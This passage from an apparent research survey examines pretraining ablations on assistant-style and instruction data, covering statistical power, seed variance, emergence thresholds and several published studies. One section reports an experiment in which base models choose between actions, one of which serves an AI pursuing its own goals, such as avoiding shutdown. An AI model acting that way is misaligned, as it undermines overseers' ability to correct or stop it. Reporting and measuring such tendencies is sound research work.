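Tests of written replies have a similar weakness when the scoring depends on how a reply looks. For example, the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, which was trained on a corpus from before ChatGPT, refused 13% of harmful requests when the prompt contained only the request and the labels "User" and "Assistant". With the same weights, it refused all of them when the prompt also described an AI assistant that gives helpful, detailed and polite answers, even though the description didn't mention refusing.

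Many of these refusals were not competent decisions to withhold help. The model often wrote nonsense under the plain prompt, and under the longer one it sometimes refused by claiming that it did not understand or could not help. A typical refusal count only checks whether a reply begins with a phrase such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry", so a model that begins every reply with an apology would get a perfect score on harmful requests. People often write such phrases online, so a model can learn them without learning to recognise harm.

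Suppose a researcher used this count in an ablation. The contaminated arm would have been trained on many assistant replies, so the plain prompt might make it respond the way Pythia did only with the longer prompt. The two arms could then differ by as much as 87 points even if neither could distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. Including harmless requests in the test would reveal this, because a model that has only learned the refusal phrase would refuse those too.

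The example also shows that an assistant-style refusal is weak evidence of contamination. Pythia's corpus contained no ChatGPT output, but the model still produced such refusals when the prompt suggested the role of an assistant.

### How many questions a small gap needs

Even when the arms really differ, a test may have too few questions to show it. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number needed:

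n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V/δ²

Here δ is the true gap, and V is the variance of the difference between the two models' scores on a single question. The value 1.96 keeps the risk of a false positive at 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the gap.

Suppose the clean arm scores 0.25 and the contaminated arm scores 0.27, a gap of 2 points near chance. The variance of a right-or-wrong score is p(1 − p), which is 0.188 for the clean arm and 0.197 for the contaminated arm. If the two arms' answers are independent, V is 0.385 and n is about 7,500.

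In Miller's example, 969 questions are enough to detect a gap of 3 points, and under the same assumptions a gap of 2 points would need about 2,200. But those assumptions are more favourable, because each model is scored by the probability it gives the correct answer and the two models largely agree on which questions are hard. Miller recommends comparing models question by question, since this agreement cancels some of the noise. Near chance there is little agreement, because no question is easy for a model that is guessing.

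However, small models can agree because they share a bias. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues note that small models tend to favour the option labelled A. Two models that always choose A will get exactly the same questions right, so a question-by-question comparison will show a gap of zero with no noise.

According to the formula, detecting the gap in the illustration takes about 100 questions at 1e22 FLOP and 2,200 at 1e21. At 6e20 FLOP, the size of the typical academic run, it takes nearly 150,000, about ten times as many as MMLU has. Of the 13 tests that Madaan and colleagues studied, only HellaSwag, TriviaQA and MMLU have more than 7,500 questions, and COPA has 100. With 300 four-option questions, a researcher can reliably detect only gaps of about 10 points or more.

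Most of the noise near chance comes from lucky guesses. Guessing scores zero on most tests of written answers, so the same formula gives only about 400 questions to tell 0% from 2%. The formula is a rough approximation when nearly every answer is wrong, but these tests still need far fewer questions than tests where guesses can score.

Scoring by the probability of the correct answer also removes the luck, but it can't create a difference that isn't there. Madaan and colleagues report that this change raised the signal-to-noise ratio on standard MMLU from 52 to 348. They divide the average score by its standard deviation across seeds, so most of the "signal" is the 25% that a model gets by guessing. If we subtract that 25% first, the ratio is about 1.8 for accuracy and 1.5 for probability, so the change doesn't improve it. The same calculation gives about 100 for accuracy on the cloze version.

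### Variation between training runs

The other source of noise is training itself. Two runs on the same data produce somewhat different models, and adding more test questions doesn't reduce that variation. For Madaan and colleagues' models, the standard deviation between seeds was 0.21 points on HellaSwag, 0.57 on MMLU and 2.15 on COPA. They kept the order of the training data fixed, so these figures may be too low for experiments that also vary it. Allen-Zhu found that changing the initial weights or the data order could move the accuracy of a 1.3-billion-parameter model by 2 to 4 points.

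If s is the standard deviation between runs, detecting a gap δ with the same reliability takes about 15.7 × (s/δ)² runs per arm, even with unlimited questions. For a gap of 2 points, this is two runs per arm if s is 0.57 points and sixteen if s is 2 points. At $600 per 1-billion-parameter model, sixteen runs in each of two arms would cost about $19,000.

In some experiments the variation is much smaller. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes repeating the last 10% of a 1.6-billion-parameter model's training on three different sets of data. MMLU scores ranged only from 36.1% to 36.3%, and the average over ten tests had a standard deviation of 0.1 points. But the three models shared the first 90% of their training, so these results don't show how much they would have differed if trained separately from the start.

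Two recent papers repeated ablations of a short period of training on artificial text before ordinary pretraining. *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (2026) reports three runs of each setup with 154-million-parameter models. In some setups the artificial text helped in one run and hurt in another, although one setup showed a consistent benefit. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) used three seeds per arm at 3 billion parameters. The effect on practical tasks was large enough to keep the same direction across seeds in every category. On BLiMP, a test of grammar, the effect ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points, which was too small for three seeds to establish its direction.

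### Runs that split into two groups

All these calculations assume that runs cluster around an average, but near a threshold they may not. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small models on each of two simple tasks, changing only the seed among models of the same size. In one task, models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and then had to add 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the runs split into two groups, one that mostly succeeded and one that mostly failed. The proportion of successful runs rose gradually with model size. A researcher who trained one model at each size could see a sudden jump or a smooth rise, depending on the seeds.

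The smallest size at which any run succeeded was well below the size at which most runs did. A threshold estimated from single runs is therefore likely to be too high, because the typical run still fails at sizes where the task can be learned.

Zhao and colleagues found the same split on MMLU. They took Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters, replaced its last attention layer and its output layer with random weights, and continued training on mixtures of news text and MMLU training questions, using 80 seeds for each mixture. With 5% MMLU data, most models scored near zero because they didn't answer in the required format. With 10%, some stayed near zero and others reached 25% or more. With more than 20%, all 80 scored around chance or better. A 1.5-billion-parameter model consistently reached that level with 10%.

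This experiment is close to an ablation of instruction data, with two important differences. The models kept most of their pretrained weights, so the results don't show how often the split would occur in training from scratch. Also, most of what the successful group learned was the answer format, since a score of 25% requires only a valid letter.

Zhao and colleagues found the same split in small models they trained from scratch to turn statements into questions. They varied the share of training sentences whose structure favours the correct grammatical rule over a simpler wrong one. When the share was 10%, the average score rose to about 80%, but individual runs scored either near zero or between 80% and 100%. Here the data changed how likely a model was to learn the rule.

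Schaeffer and colleagues' argument about all-or-nothing scoring doesn't explain these splits, because the models still fell into separate groups on MMLU and the grammar task when Zhao and colleagues measured their loss on the correct answers. Loss on the training text, however, had a single smooth peak across the 80 seeds. Two models can therefore have similar loss on that text when only one has learned the task.

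Suppose an ablation is run near the threshold, where a clean run learns the task 20% of the time and a contaminated run 60% of the time (these figures are invented). With one run per arm, the contaminated arm will come out ahead in 48% of experiments and the clean arm in 8%. In the other 44% they tie, because both runs succeed or both fail. With three runs per arm, there is a 51% chance that every clean run fails, which would suggest that the task is impossible to learn from ordinary text. It would take 14 clean runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one succeed.

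The result can also depend on when training stops. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) follows Pythia models of 14 million to 410 million parameters through training, with ten seeds for each size. Abilities appeared abruptly when the model learned the attention patterns the task requires (roughly, which earlier words to use when predicting the next one), and this happened at different times in different runs.

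Larger models' scores can also jump. Madaan and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter model whose score on standard MMLU rose suddenly after about 800 billion tokens, or 6e22 FLOP. Scores for Index-1.9B, a model from the Chinese company Bilibili, also jumped midway through training. If the contaminated arm jumps shortly before the planned end of training and the clean arm would have jumped shortly after, the final scores will show a large gap that a slightly longer run would have closed.

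## What controlled ablations have found so far

*Index SLM Technical Report* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a rare published ablation that changes only the instruction data. It used Index-1.9B, the Bilibili model whose scores jumped midway through training. The researchers first trained a 1.9-billion-parameter model at a constant learning rate on ordinary text, mostly Chinese and English. From one saved checkpoint, they then ran two versions of the learning-rate decay phase, each lasting 50,000 steps. The clean branch continued with ordinary text, including a higher share of books, papers and encyclopedias. The contaminated branch followed the same recipe but included 7% instruction data.

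At 4 million tokens per step, each branch processed 200 billion tokens and used about 2.3e21 FLOP beyond the training they shared. The instruction data would then total about 14 billion tokens, nearly 19,000 times the size of LIMA's training set.

The company also released a pair of full-length models, each trained on 2.8 trillion tokens (3.2e22 FLOP). Index-1.9B-Base had instruction data in its decay phase, while Index-1.9B-Pure had none at all. The table gives scores for both pairs. C-Eval and CMMLU are Chinese exam tests similar to MMLU.

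| Test | Clean branch | Branch with 7% instruction data | Released Pure | Released Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 43.75 | 51.21 | 46.24 | 52.53 |
| C-Eval | 43.61 | 52.41 | 46.53 | 57.01 |
| CMMLU | 42.35 | 49.79 | 45.19 | 52.79 |
| ARC-Challenge | 42.75 | 59.57 | 41.97 | 65.15 |
| ARC-Easy | 61.61 | 78.86 | 61.10 | 81.35 |
| HellaSwag | 63.21 | 57.80 | 62.63 | 80.69 |
| GSM8K | 12.81 | 28.89 | 12.59 | 28.20 |
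| HumanEval | 12.20 | 18.29 | 12.2 | 18.9 |

Pure averaged 50.61 on the first six tests, and Base averaged 64.92. Li and colleagues present this mainly as a warning about leaderboards, because developers who add instruction data without disclosing it can outrank those who add none.

The branches differ by 7.5 points on MMLU and 16 on GSM8K. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that newer models beat older ones by similar margins, 7 and 19 points, at equal compute. They could reproduce that lead only by fine-tuning old models. The Index experiment produced a similar lead by mixing instruction data into pretraining, which makes their explanation more convincing. The match may be partly luck, because a different share of instruction data would probably have given a different gap.

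Each branch had only one run, but the MMLU gap is 13 times the standard deviation that Madaan and colleagues measured between seeds at 7 billion parameters. The HumanEval result is much weaker evidence. The contaminated branch solved 30 of the 164 problems and the clean branch solved 20, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### Why HellaSwag moved in both directions

Instruction data lowered the HellaSwag score by 5 points in the branches but raised it by 18 in the released pair. The average gain was 8.7 points in the branches and 14.3 in the released pair, and HellaSwag accounts for most of that difference.

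The scoring may be part of the reason. For HellaSwag and the two ARC tests, Li and colleagues scored each model both by the probability of the option's text and by the probability of its letter, and reported the higher score. The reported score for a clean model that can't match answers to letters would come from the text, while a contaminated model's might come from the letter, so two numbers in the same row could come from different formats.

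Base's score of 80.69 looks like the result of practice with the format, because it is higher than the 76.22 that Llama-2-13B scored in the same evaluation with about seven times as many parameters. The contaminated branch's decay phase was half as long as Base's, so it may not have learned to answer HellaSwag by letter. This is only a guess, and Li and colleagues do not discuss the reversal. Whatever the explanation, the HellaSwag scores of the two pairs support opposite conclusions about the value of instruction data.

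### Leaving the floor on ordinary text

During the first trillion tokens of training, the model scored about 26 on MMLU and 27 on C-Eval, barely better than guessing. Between 1.0 and 1.2 trillion tokens, the scores rose to about 33 and 36, though neither the learning rate nor the data mixture had changed. Li and colleagues suggest that good data combined with a high learning rate might be responsible, but say they can't yet explain the jump.

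By the compute formula, the jump happened between 1.1e22 and 1.4e22 FLOP, a range that includes the 1.3e22 threshold Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fitted for MMLU. The match may well be a coincidence, because two other models, OpenLLaMA and the 13-billion-parameter model from Madaan and colleagues, rose above chance only at roughly four to five times that compute.

The jump matters mainly because it came before the decay phase, when the model was training on what Li and colleagues call natural text. The model started answering multiple-choice questions without any added instruction data. A researcher who had stopped a clean run at 1 trillion tokens would have found a model that could only guess, and might have concluded that ordinary text doesn't teach this skill, when 20% more training would have shown that it does.

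These results don't show whether the clean model follows instructions. GSM8K and HumanEval require written answers, but only to mathematics and programming problems. Li and colleagues built a test with more than 300 prompts, some about instruction following, and used it on chat models they had fine-tuned from Base, but they report no such comparison of Pure and Base. Both models are public, so anyone could give them URIAL's three worked examples and compare their replies.

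### Better mathematics without better instruction following

In *MixtureVitae*, Nguyen, May and colleagues (2025) did test instruction following in base models, using a different corpus. They assembled 211 billion tokens of public-domain and openly licensed text, including a large portion of instruction, reasoning and mathematics data. They trained three models on 100 billion tokens each, one on the full mixture, one on the mixture without its web pages, and one on the mixture without its instruction portion. MBPP, in the table below, is a set of basic Python problems.

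| Training data | GSM8K | MBPP | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full mixture | 47% | 34% | 14% |
| Without web pages | 41% | 33% | 18% |
| Without instruction portion | 3% | 14% | 19% |

The main models in this work have 130 million to 1.7 billion parameters. If the ablation used the largest size, training each model took about 1.0e21 FLOP, about a twentieth of the GSM8K threshold that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fitted for models without fine-tuning. Yet the model trained on the full mixture solved nearly half the problems. This strongly supports the view that task data lowers the scale at which an ability appears, at least for school mathematics.

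The model had a lot of relevant practice, because the instruction portion includes GSM8K's own training problems and other large sets of mathematics exercises. Nguyen and colleagues also checked their main models' training data for leaked test questions, and the scores held up when they removed every overlapping question. So the model probably learned to solve this kind of problem rather than memorising the answers.

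On IFEval, which checks whether a reply follows instructions such as a minimum length, the model trained without the instruction portion scored 5 points higher. That difference is too uncertain to show that instruction data is harmful. The test has roughly 540 prompts, so the standard error of the difference is over 2 points even before allowing for variation between training runs.

IFEval also seems to be near its floor at this size. The floor is above zero because a model can satisfy some instructions by accident, for example by writing a short reply that happens to contain no commas. Nguyen and colleagues trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 300 billion tokens from each of several corpora, and the IFEval scores ranged only from 9% to 20%. The highest score came from the model trained on C4, a corpus of web pages collected before 2020, which can't contain ChatGPT output. SmolLM2, a model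 of the same size trained on 11 trillion tokens, scored 18%. The ablation therefore gives almost no information about instruction following, though its result for mathematics is clear.

In the comparison between corpora, most models stayed close to chance on MMLU up to 300 billion tokens (3.1e21 FLOP), but the model trained on MixtureVitae rose above chance. One other model caught up at about 260 billion tokens. This again fits the idea that instruction data lowers the threshold, but the corpora differ in far more than their instruction data.

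### Replies to open-ended requests

In *Comprehensive Study of Bilingual and Multi-category Instruction Pre-training*, Kodama and Oda (2026) measured something closer to an assistant's work. They continued pretraining four base models with 1.2 to 1.8 billion parameters for 25,000 steps on mixtures of ordinary text and instruction data in English and Japanese. The share of instruction data ranged from 0% to 100%. One model was trained on about 105 billion tokens in this stage, and the other three, which used longer sequences, on about 210 billion.

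The researchers tested the models on MT-Bench, a set of requests covering writing, role-play, reasoning, mathematics and programming. OpenAI's GPT-4o graded each reply from 1 to 10. Scores improved as the share of instruction data increased, with by far the largest gain between 0% and 20% and little gain beyond 80%. The models with no instruction data did very badly unless the researchers fine-tuned them afterwards.

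For one of the models, llm-jp-3-1.8b, we can work out the scores before fine-tuning from the scores afterward and the percentage improvement. On English requests about programming, mathematics and reasoning, the version with no added instruction data must have scored between 1.0 and 1.3, which is practically the lowest possible score. The version trained on an even mix of four kinds of instruction data must have scored between 3.2 and 3.9.

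Kodama and Oda conclude that training on raw text alone does not give a model the conversational and instruction-following abilities that MT-Bench requires. Their evidence supports a narrower conclusion, because MT-Bench gives the model a request without worked examples and so measures whether a base model responds helpfully without being shown how. The URIAL prompt was created because base models that fail this test may do well after three examples. Repeating the experiment with such a prompt might show a much smaller gap.

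The clean arm may also have been contaminated. The developers of Qwen2.5-1.5b and Llama 3.2-1b have not disclosed their pretraining data, which may include instruction data. The other two base models had no deliberate instruction stage, but Kodama and Oda note that a few request-and-response pairs may have got into their corpora. This probably matters little for the result, because such contamination should have raised the clean arm's scores, which were still close to the minimum.

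The low scores may not be due to a lack of compute. The researchers trained one of the four models themselves, with 1.3 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens. This took about 1.2e23 FLOP, more than a third of GPT-3's compute, but the model has less than 1% as many parameters as GPT-3. The average scores of the four clean models seem to have been about as low as those of llm-jp-3-1.8b, and since 1 is the lowest possible grade, no single model can have done much better. A small network trained for a very long time may therefore stay below a threshold that a larger one would pass with the same compute.

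### Whether later training removes the gap

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that the newer models' lead disappeared once all models received the same fine-tuning, but Kodama and Oda found that a gap remained after they fine-tuned both versions of llm-jp-3-1.8b on the same 270,000 examples. The clean version scored 2.6 on English programming requests and 2.1 in mathematics, while the version with mixed instruction data scored 4.1 and 3.6. However, the fine-tuning data contained about 176 million tokens, compared with tens of billions of instruction tokens in the preceding stage, so the clean version had still been trained on far less instruction data.

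A larger experiment at Nvidia also found a lasting gap. In *Front-Loading Reasoning*, Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025) trained four 8-billion-parameter models from scratch on 1 trillion tokens each (4.8e22 FLOP). They trained one only on a general corpus that included web text, mathematics and code. For the other three, they replaced a fifth of the tokens with questions and answers that involve reasoning. The first of the three used a large, varied collection, the second a small set of carefully selected long solutions, and the third both.

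Averaged over four kinds of test, the base models scored 52.7 without reasoning data, 55.0 with the small set, 64.1 with the large set and 64.1 with both. The large set raised the mathematics average from 47.2 to 75.6. It changed scores on tests of common sense and reading, such as HellaSwag, by less than 1 point, so an ablation that used only tests of that kind would have shown almost no effect.

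Akter and colleagues then fine-tuned all four models on the small set of long solutions. The table shows the average score across all their tests and the score on IFEval alone.

| Reasoning data in pretraining | Average after fine-tuning | IFEval after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.9 | 30.6 |
| Small, carefully selected set | 37.3 | 34.1 |
| Large, varied collection | 46.7 | 46.8 |
| Both | 51.0 | 49.8 |

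Doubling the fine-tuning data raised the clean model's average only to 34.0, still below the weakest of the other models. After reinforcement learning, the clean model averaged 37.9 on the final set of tests, and the model with both kinds of data averaged 56.7. Akter and colleagues take this as proof that fine-tuning cannot make up for a lack of reasoning data in pretraining. That seems too strong, because the contaminated models saw about 200 billion tokens of reasoning data in pretraining, and the researchers tried only one doubling of the fine-tuning data. Much longer fine-tuning might have closed the gap.

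Still, assistant-style data probably teaches more than a format. All four models had the same fine-tuning on worked solutions, which should have taught them the format, yet they still differed by up to 21 points. The most likely explanation is that 200 billion tokens of worked problems also teach a good deal of mathematics and science. If so, a clean arm without this data lacks both subject matter and examples of how an assistant replies, and we can't tell from the ablation which of the two the model needed.

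The small collection's modest gain may reflect repetition as much as its narrower range of problems. It has 1.2 million examples, so if it also filled a fifth of the corpus, each example would have had to supply about 167,000 tokens. The examples can't be nearly that long, so the model would have seen each one many times.

The IFEval results are the best evidence from this group that pretraining data can improve instruction following. But the models tested had been fine-tuned, and the choice of fine-tuning data mattered about as much as the pretraining data. Averaged over the three contaminated models, the IFEval score was 43.6 after fine-tuning on the small set and 56.4 after fine-tuning on both collections. Akter and colleagues do not give IFEval scores for the base models, so we can't tell whether the clean base model would have followed instructions with a few examples in its prompt.

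### Comparisons between model sizes

Measuring how the effect of data changes with scale requires ablations at more than one model size. Kodama and Oda also trained a 13-billion-parameter model from the same family as llm-jp-3-1.8b. Both models had started with the same corpus and number of tokens, and both then trained for equally long on data that was about 60% instruction data. Before fine-tuning, the larger model scored 5.66 on the English MT-Bench and 6.24 on the Japanese version, compared with 4.64 and 5.56 for the smaller model.

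Kodama and Oda did not train a 13-billion-parameter model without instruction data, so their result does not reproduce the benefit of instruction data at that size, although they say it does. The larger model was better by about a point, but a version without that data might have been better by two points or by none. Testing the 0% mixture at 13 billion parameters would have shown whether a model without instruction data starts to score above the floor as it grows.

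They also cite *DataDecide* to argue that their findings about mixtures will probably hold for larger models. *DataDecide* gives some reason to expect the ranking of mixtures to carry over, but its models had at most 1 billion parameters and none of its tests involved open-ended requests. It doesn't show that the MT-Bench gap between the 0% and 20% mixtures will remain large in bigger models.

*Echo Chamber* (Zhao, Meterez and colleagues, 2025) compares models with 150 million and 1 billion parameters, trained from scratch on the same data. The researchers used mixtures of mathematical text and several sets of worked problems, some with solutions written as short programs and others with solutions in ordinary language. They then used reinforcement learning to improve the models' answers and tracked which kind of solution came to dominate.

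Each model tended to settle on one style of solution from its pretraining data, and the style could depend on the model's size. Smaller models favoured the simpler, program-like solutions, while larger ones moved towards ordinary language. The same instruction data can therefore lead to different behaviour in models whose sizes differ by less than a factor of ten. A researcher who studied only the small model would have been wrong about which part of the data shapes the larger model's answers. However, the experiment concerns mathematics after reinforcement learning and doesn't test whether a base model needs assistant-style data to follow instructions.

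### An ablation of text about AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, varied a different part of the training data, the text that discusses AI. They tested whether training a model on text about badly behaved AI systems makes it more likely to behave badly when told that it is an AI system. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text and another 50 billion tokens of longer and better documents, which takes about 2.3e22 FLOP.

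The researchers trained the first model on the unfiltered corpus. For the second, they used a list of terms to remove most discussion of AI, which affected 9.3% of the main pretraining data. The other two trained on the unfiltered corpus with about 1% artificial documents added, in which AI systems make either harmful or responsible choices. The researchers then gave each base model thousands of scenarios with two possible actions, one of which would serve an AI pursuing its own goals, for example by avoiding shutdown. The table shows how often each model chose that action.

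| Training data | Scenarios covered by the artificial documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about harmful AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about responsible AI added | 9% | 6% |

The documents about responsible AI had a large effect, including on scenarios they did not cover. Tice and colleagues presented the two actions in both orders, so a model that guessed would choose the harmful one 50% of the time. Guessing therefore can't explain the fall in harmful choices from 45% to 9%. The effect of the documents about harmful AI is doubtful, because the rise from 45% to 51% after training on them could mean that the model came to expect worse behaviour from AI, or only that it became less able to choose between the actions.

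The researchers gave all of these models 1 billion tokens of practice questions in the last stage of pretraining, which avoided one of the problems with multiple-choice tests. They cite Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' work as a reason for this. The practice questions made the comparison of behaviour more sensitive, but they also mean that even the filtered model saw some assistant-style data.

They also found that the timing of the artificial documents made only a small difference. When they added the documents about responsible AI only in the final 1% of training, the model chose the harmful action 15.2% of the time after post-training. When they included documents throughout pretraining, which required about ten times as many artificial tokens, it did so 13.2% of the time. This is encouraging for researchers who have only enough compute to repeat the decay phase, but the result may not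 hold for data that teaches a skill.

Tice and colleagues point out that their models are orders of magnitude smaller than the largest commercial ones, and that nobody knows how such interventions scale. It is unclear whether a fixed amount of text would be enough to influence a larger model, or whether the effect would survive much more extensive post-training. They could not afford to repeat the runs with different seeds, and their models can't handle the long documents and tool use that a more realistic test would require. They do cite earlier evidence that the influence of pretraining grows with more parameters and data.

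The experiment provides very little evidence about few-shot instruction following. Adding stories about responsible AI could change what a model predicts an assistant will do without making it better at carrying out requests. After the same post-training, the filtered and unfiltered models scored 61% and 62% on IFEval. But the post-training included more than 2 million conversations, which would probably have hidden any earlier difference.

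### The runs on one scale

The table orders the runs by compute and compares them with the fitted MMLU threshold of 1.3e22 FLOP. The figure for the Index branches is a range because the jump came before the researchers split the run, and the constant-rate phase lasted at most 2.4 trillion tokens. The figures for Kodama and Oda include the original pretraining. *Echo Chamber* is not in the table because its main results come after reinforcement learning.

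| Run | Parameters | Compute (FLOP) | Multiple of MMLU threshold | Test of instruction following in the base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues, no instruction portion | up to 1.7B | up to 1.0e21 | up to 0.08 | IFEval |
| Li and colleagues, two branches | 1.9B | 1.6e22 to 3.0e22 | 1.2 to 2.3 | none |
| Tice and colleagues, text about AI | 6.9B | 2.3e22 | 1.8 | none |
| Kodama and Oda, llm-jp-3-1.8b | 1.8B | 2.4e22 | 1.8 | MT-Bench |
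| Li and colleagues, Pure and Base | 1.9B | 3.2e22 | 2.5 | none |
| Akter and colleagues, reasoning data | 8B | 4.8e22 | 3.7 | none |
| Kodama and Oda, 1.3B model | 1.3B | 1.2e23 | 9 | MT-Bench |
| Kodama and Oda, 13B model without a clean arm | 13B | 2.0e23 | 15 | MT-Bench |
| Grok 4, for comparison | not public | 5e26 | 38,000 | none |

Most of these experiments used more compute than the MMLU threshold, so they avoided the simplest failure, in which both arms guess on exam questions. This gives little reassurance about open-ended requests, because nobody has measured the threshold for those. On MT-Bench, the clean models scored near the floor even with up to nine times the compute of the MMLU threshold. Nobody tested instruction following in the base versions of the largest clean models, Nvidia's 8-billion-parameter model and Tice and colleagues' 6.9-billion-parameter models.

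None of these ablations compared few-shot instruction following between models trained on clean and contaminated data at two clearly different sizes. Kodama and Oda ran the full range of mixtures on four models, but the largest had only 1.5 times as many parameters as the smallest. The models also came from different developers and had been trained on different data, so any difference between them would have been hard to attribute to size.

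There is also no known study that removes chatbot transcripts from a web corpus, leaves everything else in place and measures how well the resulting base model follows instructions. The experiments by Li and colleagues and by Nguyen and colleagues mainly concern instruction data that developers add deliberately. Li and colleagues say they strictly filtered instruction-like text from Pure's corpus, but they don't describe the filter, so we can't tell whether it caught conversations people copied onto web pages. Tice and colleagues' filter targeted discussion of AI, so it would have missed transcripts that never mention AI. The C4 data used to train the 1.7-billion-parameter model certainly contains no ChatGPT transcripts, but there is no matching model trained on the same pages with transcripts added.

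## How the amount of assistant data interacts with model size

In the Index-1.9B ablation, instruction data made up 7% of the contaminated branch's decay phase. Larger models usually train on more text, so anyone who repeats such an experiment with one has to choose between keeping the share of assistant-style data constant, which increases the amount, and keeping the amount constant, which lowers the share.

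### One filter, corpora of different lengths

Suppose that 0.1% of a web corpus is assistant-style text and that a filter removes 99% of that text. The contaminated arm trains on the unfiltered corpus and the clean arm on the filtered one.

| Training tokens | Assistant text, contaminated arm | Assistant text, clean arm | Removal rate that would leave 1M tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 billion | 100 million | 1 million | 99% |
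| 1 trillion | 1 billion | 10 million | 99.9% |
| 15 trillion | 15 billion | 150 million | 99.993% |

The large clean arm trains on 150 million tokens of assistant-style text, 50% more than the small contaminated arm, but the share of such text in its training data is a hundred times smaller. Whether the large arm counts as clean depends on which affects the model, the number of assistant-style tokens or their share of the data.

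The 0.1% doesn't affect this comparison. If a filter misses a fraction m of the assistant text, the large clean arm contains as much assistant text as the small contaminated arm once its corpus is 1/m times as long. That is 100 times as long for a filter that misses 1%, and 50 times for one that misses 2%.

A removal rate of 99% is optimistic. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes a filter for hazardous knowledge that removed 8.42% of the documents in a 500-billion-token corpus. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that the classifier from that project catches 98% of the text it targets, but only 44% of what it flags is that kind of text. A filter for assistant-style text would probably make similar mistakes, and many of its false positives would be helpful forum answers, which the clean arm is supposed to keep. Some assistant-style text will get through any filter,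 just as later facts got past talkie's cutoff date.

### A critical share

Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, tested how much a model learns from a source that makes up only part of its corpus. They invented hundreds of thousands of people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer, and wrote the facts out in varied sentences. They mixed these biographies with ordinary web text and trained models from scratch on the mixture. They tested each model by giving it the start of a sentence, such as a person's name followed by "birthplace is", and counted its answer as correct only if it was exactly right.

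The table shows results for models with 70 million parameters and 320,000 biographies. Guessing would score about 0.4%.

| Share of biographies | Training tokens | Biography tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 32 billion | 6.4 billion | 0.4% |
| 25% | 32 billion | 8.0 billion | 0.8% |
| 30% | 32 billion | 9.6 billion | 7.3% |
| 35% | 32 billion | 11.2 billion | 27.5% |
| 40% | 32 billion | 12.8 billion | 40.4% |
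| 45% | 32 billion | 14.4 billion | 58.1% |
| 20% | 512 billion | 102 billion | near zero |

The model in the last row trained on each biography about 3,000 times and on eight times as many biography tokens as the model with a 40% share, yet it learned almost nothing from them. At a fixed model size, learning depended on the share of biographies in the training data rather than the number of biography tokens.

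Model size had the same kind of effect. When Gu and colleagues held the share constant and trained larger models, accuracy stayed near zero up to a certain size and then rose quickly to more than 60%. Smaller shares required larger models before accuracy rose. The jump also appeared in the models' loss, so all-or-nothing scoring doesn't explain it. Gu and colleagues repeated the 70-million-parameter runs with three seeds and got the same pattern, but they lacked the resources to repeat every experiment.

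### Why a small model learns nothing from a rare source

Gu and colleagues explain the jump by comparing a model to someone packing a bag of limited size. Training favours whatever use of the model's capacity lowers the total loss most. Let r be the share of biographies, and p the frequency of each fact within them. Storing one more bit about the biographies lowers the total loss by rp. If the loss on web text falls with capacity M as C + A/M^α, where A, C and α are constants, then spending that bit on web text lowers the total loss by about

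(1 − r) × αA / M^(α+1)

In a small model, M is small and this gain is large, so all the capacity goes to web text. As models get bigger, web text offers less and less for each extra bit. Once its gain falls below rp, the model starts to store biographies. Setting the two gains equal gives the critical share, which for small r is approximately

r = αA / (p × M^(α+1))

So the critical share should fall slightly faster than model size grows. To check this, the researchers repeated some biographies more than others and looked for the rarest ones each model could still complete. The critical frequency fell with model size to the power 1.15, close to the 1.28 they had predicted from the loss on web text.

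By the measured exponent, a model with ten times the parameters can learn facts that are 14 times rarer. If its corpus is also ten times as long, each fact needs about 0.7 times as many appearances in total. The required number of appearances therefore changes little when model and corpus grow together, even though whether a model of fixed size learns a fact depends on the fact's share of the corpus.

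This matters for the filter example. Suppose 0.1% is the smallest share of assistant-style text that a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens can learn from. At 70 billion parameters, that critical share would be about 130 times lower, or 0.00075%. The clean arm of the 15-trillion-token run is above this, at 0.001%, so the large clean model could learn from the text its filter missed, whichever way we measure the dose. This is a long extrapolation, since the largest models Gu and colleagues trained had 6.9 billion parameters. But it shows that a low share is not enough to make a large model clean.

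### Facts and procedures

Chatbot transcripts all repeat the same pattern of request and reply, unlike biographies, which each contain different facts. This pattern appears throughout the rare source, so its p in the formula is much higher than that of a single person's birthplace, and its critical share should be much lower.

One of Gu and colleagues' own experiments supports this. They added examples of finding the largest of 30 numbers to a collection of mathematical web pages, then mixed that collection half and half with general web text. A model with 70 million parameters solved 60% of new problems after training on fewer than 3,500 different examples. These made up roughly 0.01% of its training tokens, whereas biographies needed 30% or more at the same model size. There was still a critical share and a critical model size, but both were much lower.

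Learning to answer requests is surely harder than learning to find the largest number in a list. But if the basic pattern has a similarly low critical share, even a small model in the clean arm could learn it from the assistant text that the filter missed. Models in both arms would then answer requests about equally well, and a researcher would wrongly conclude that ordinary human text was enough to teach this.

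Assistant-style data also contains thousands of separate facts and methods, which may behave more like biographies. For these, a small ablation is likely to err in the other direction. A modest amount of assistant data could be below the critical share for a 1-billion-parameter model but above it for a much larger one, so the small experiment would find no benefit from data that would help the large model.

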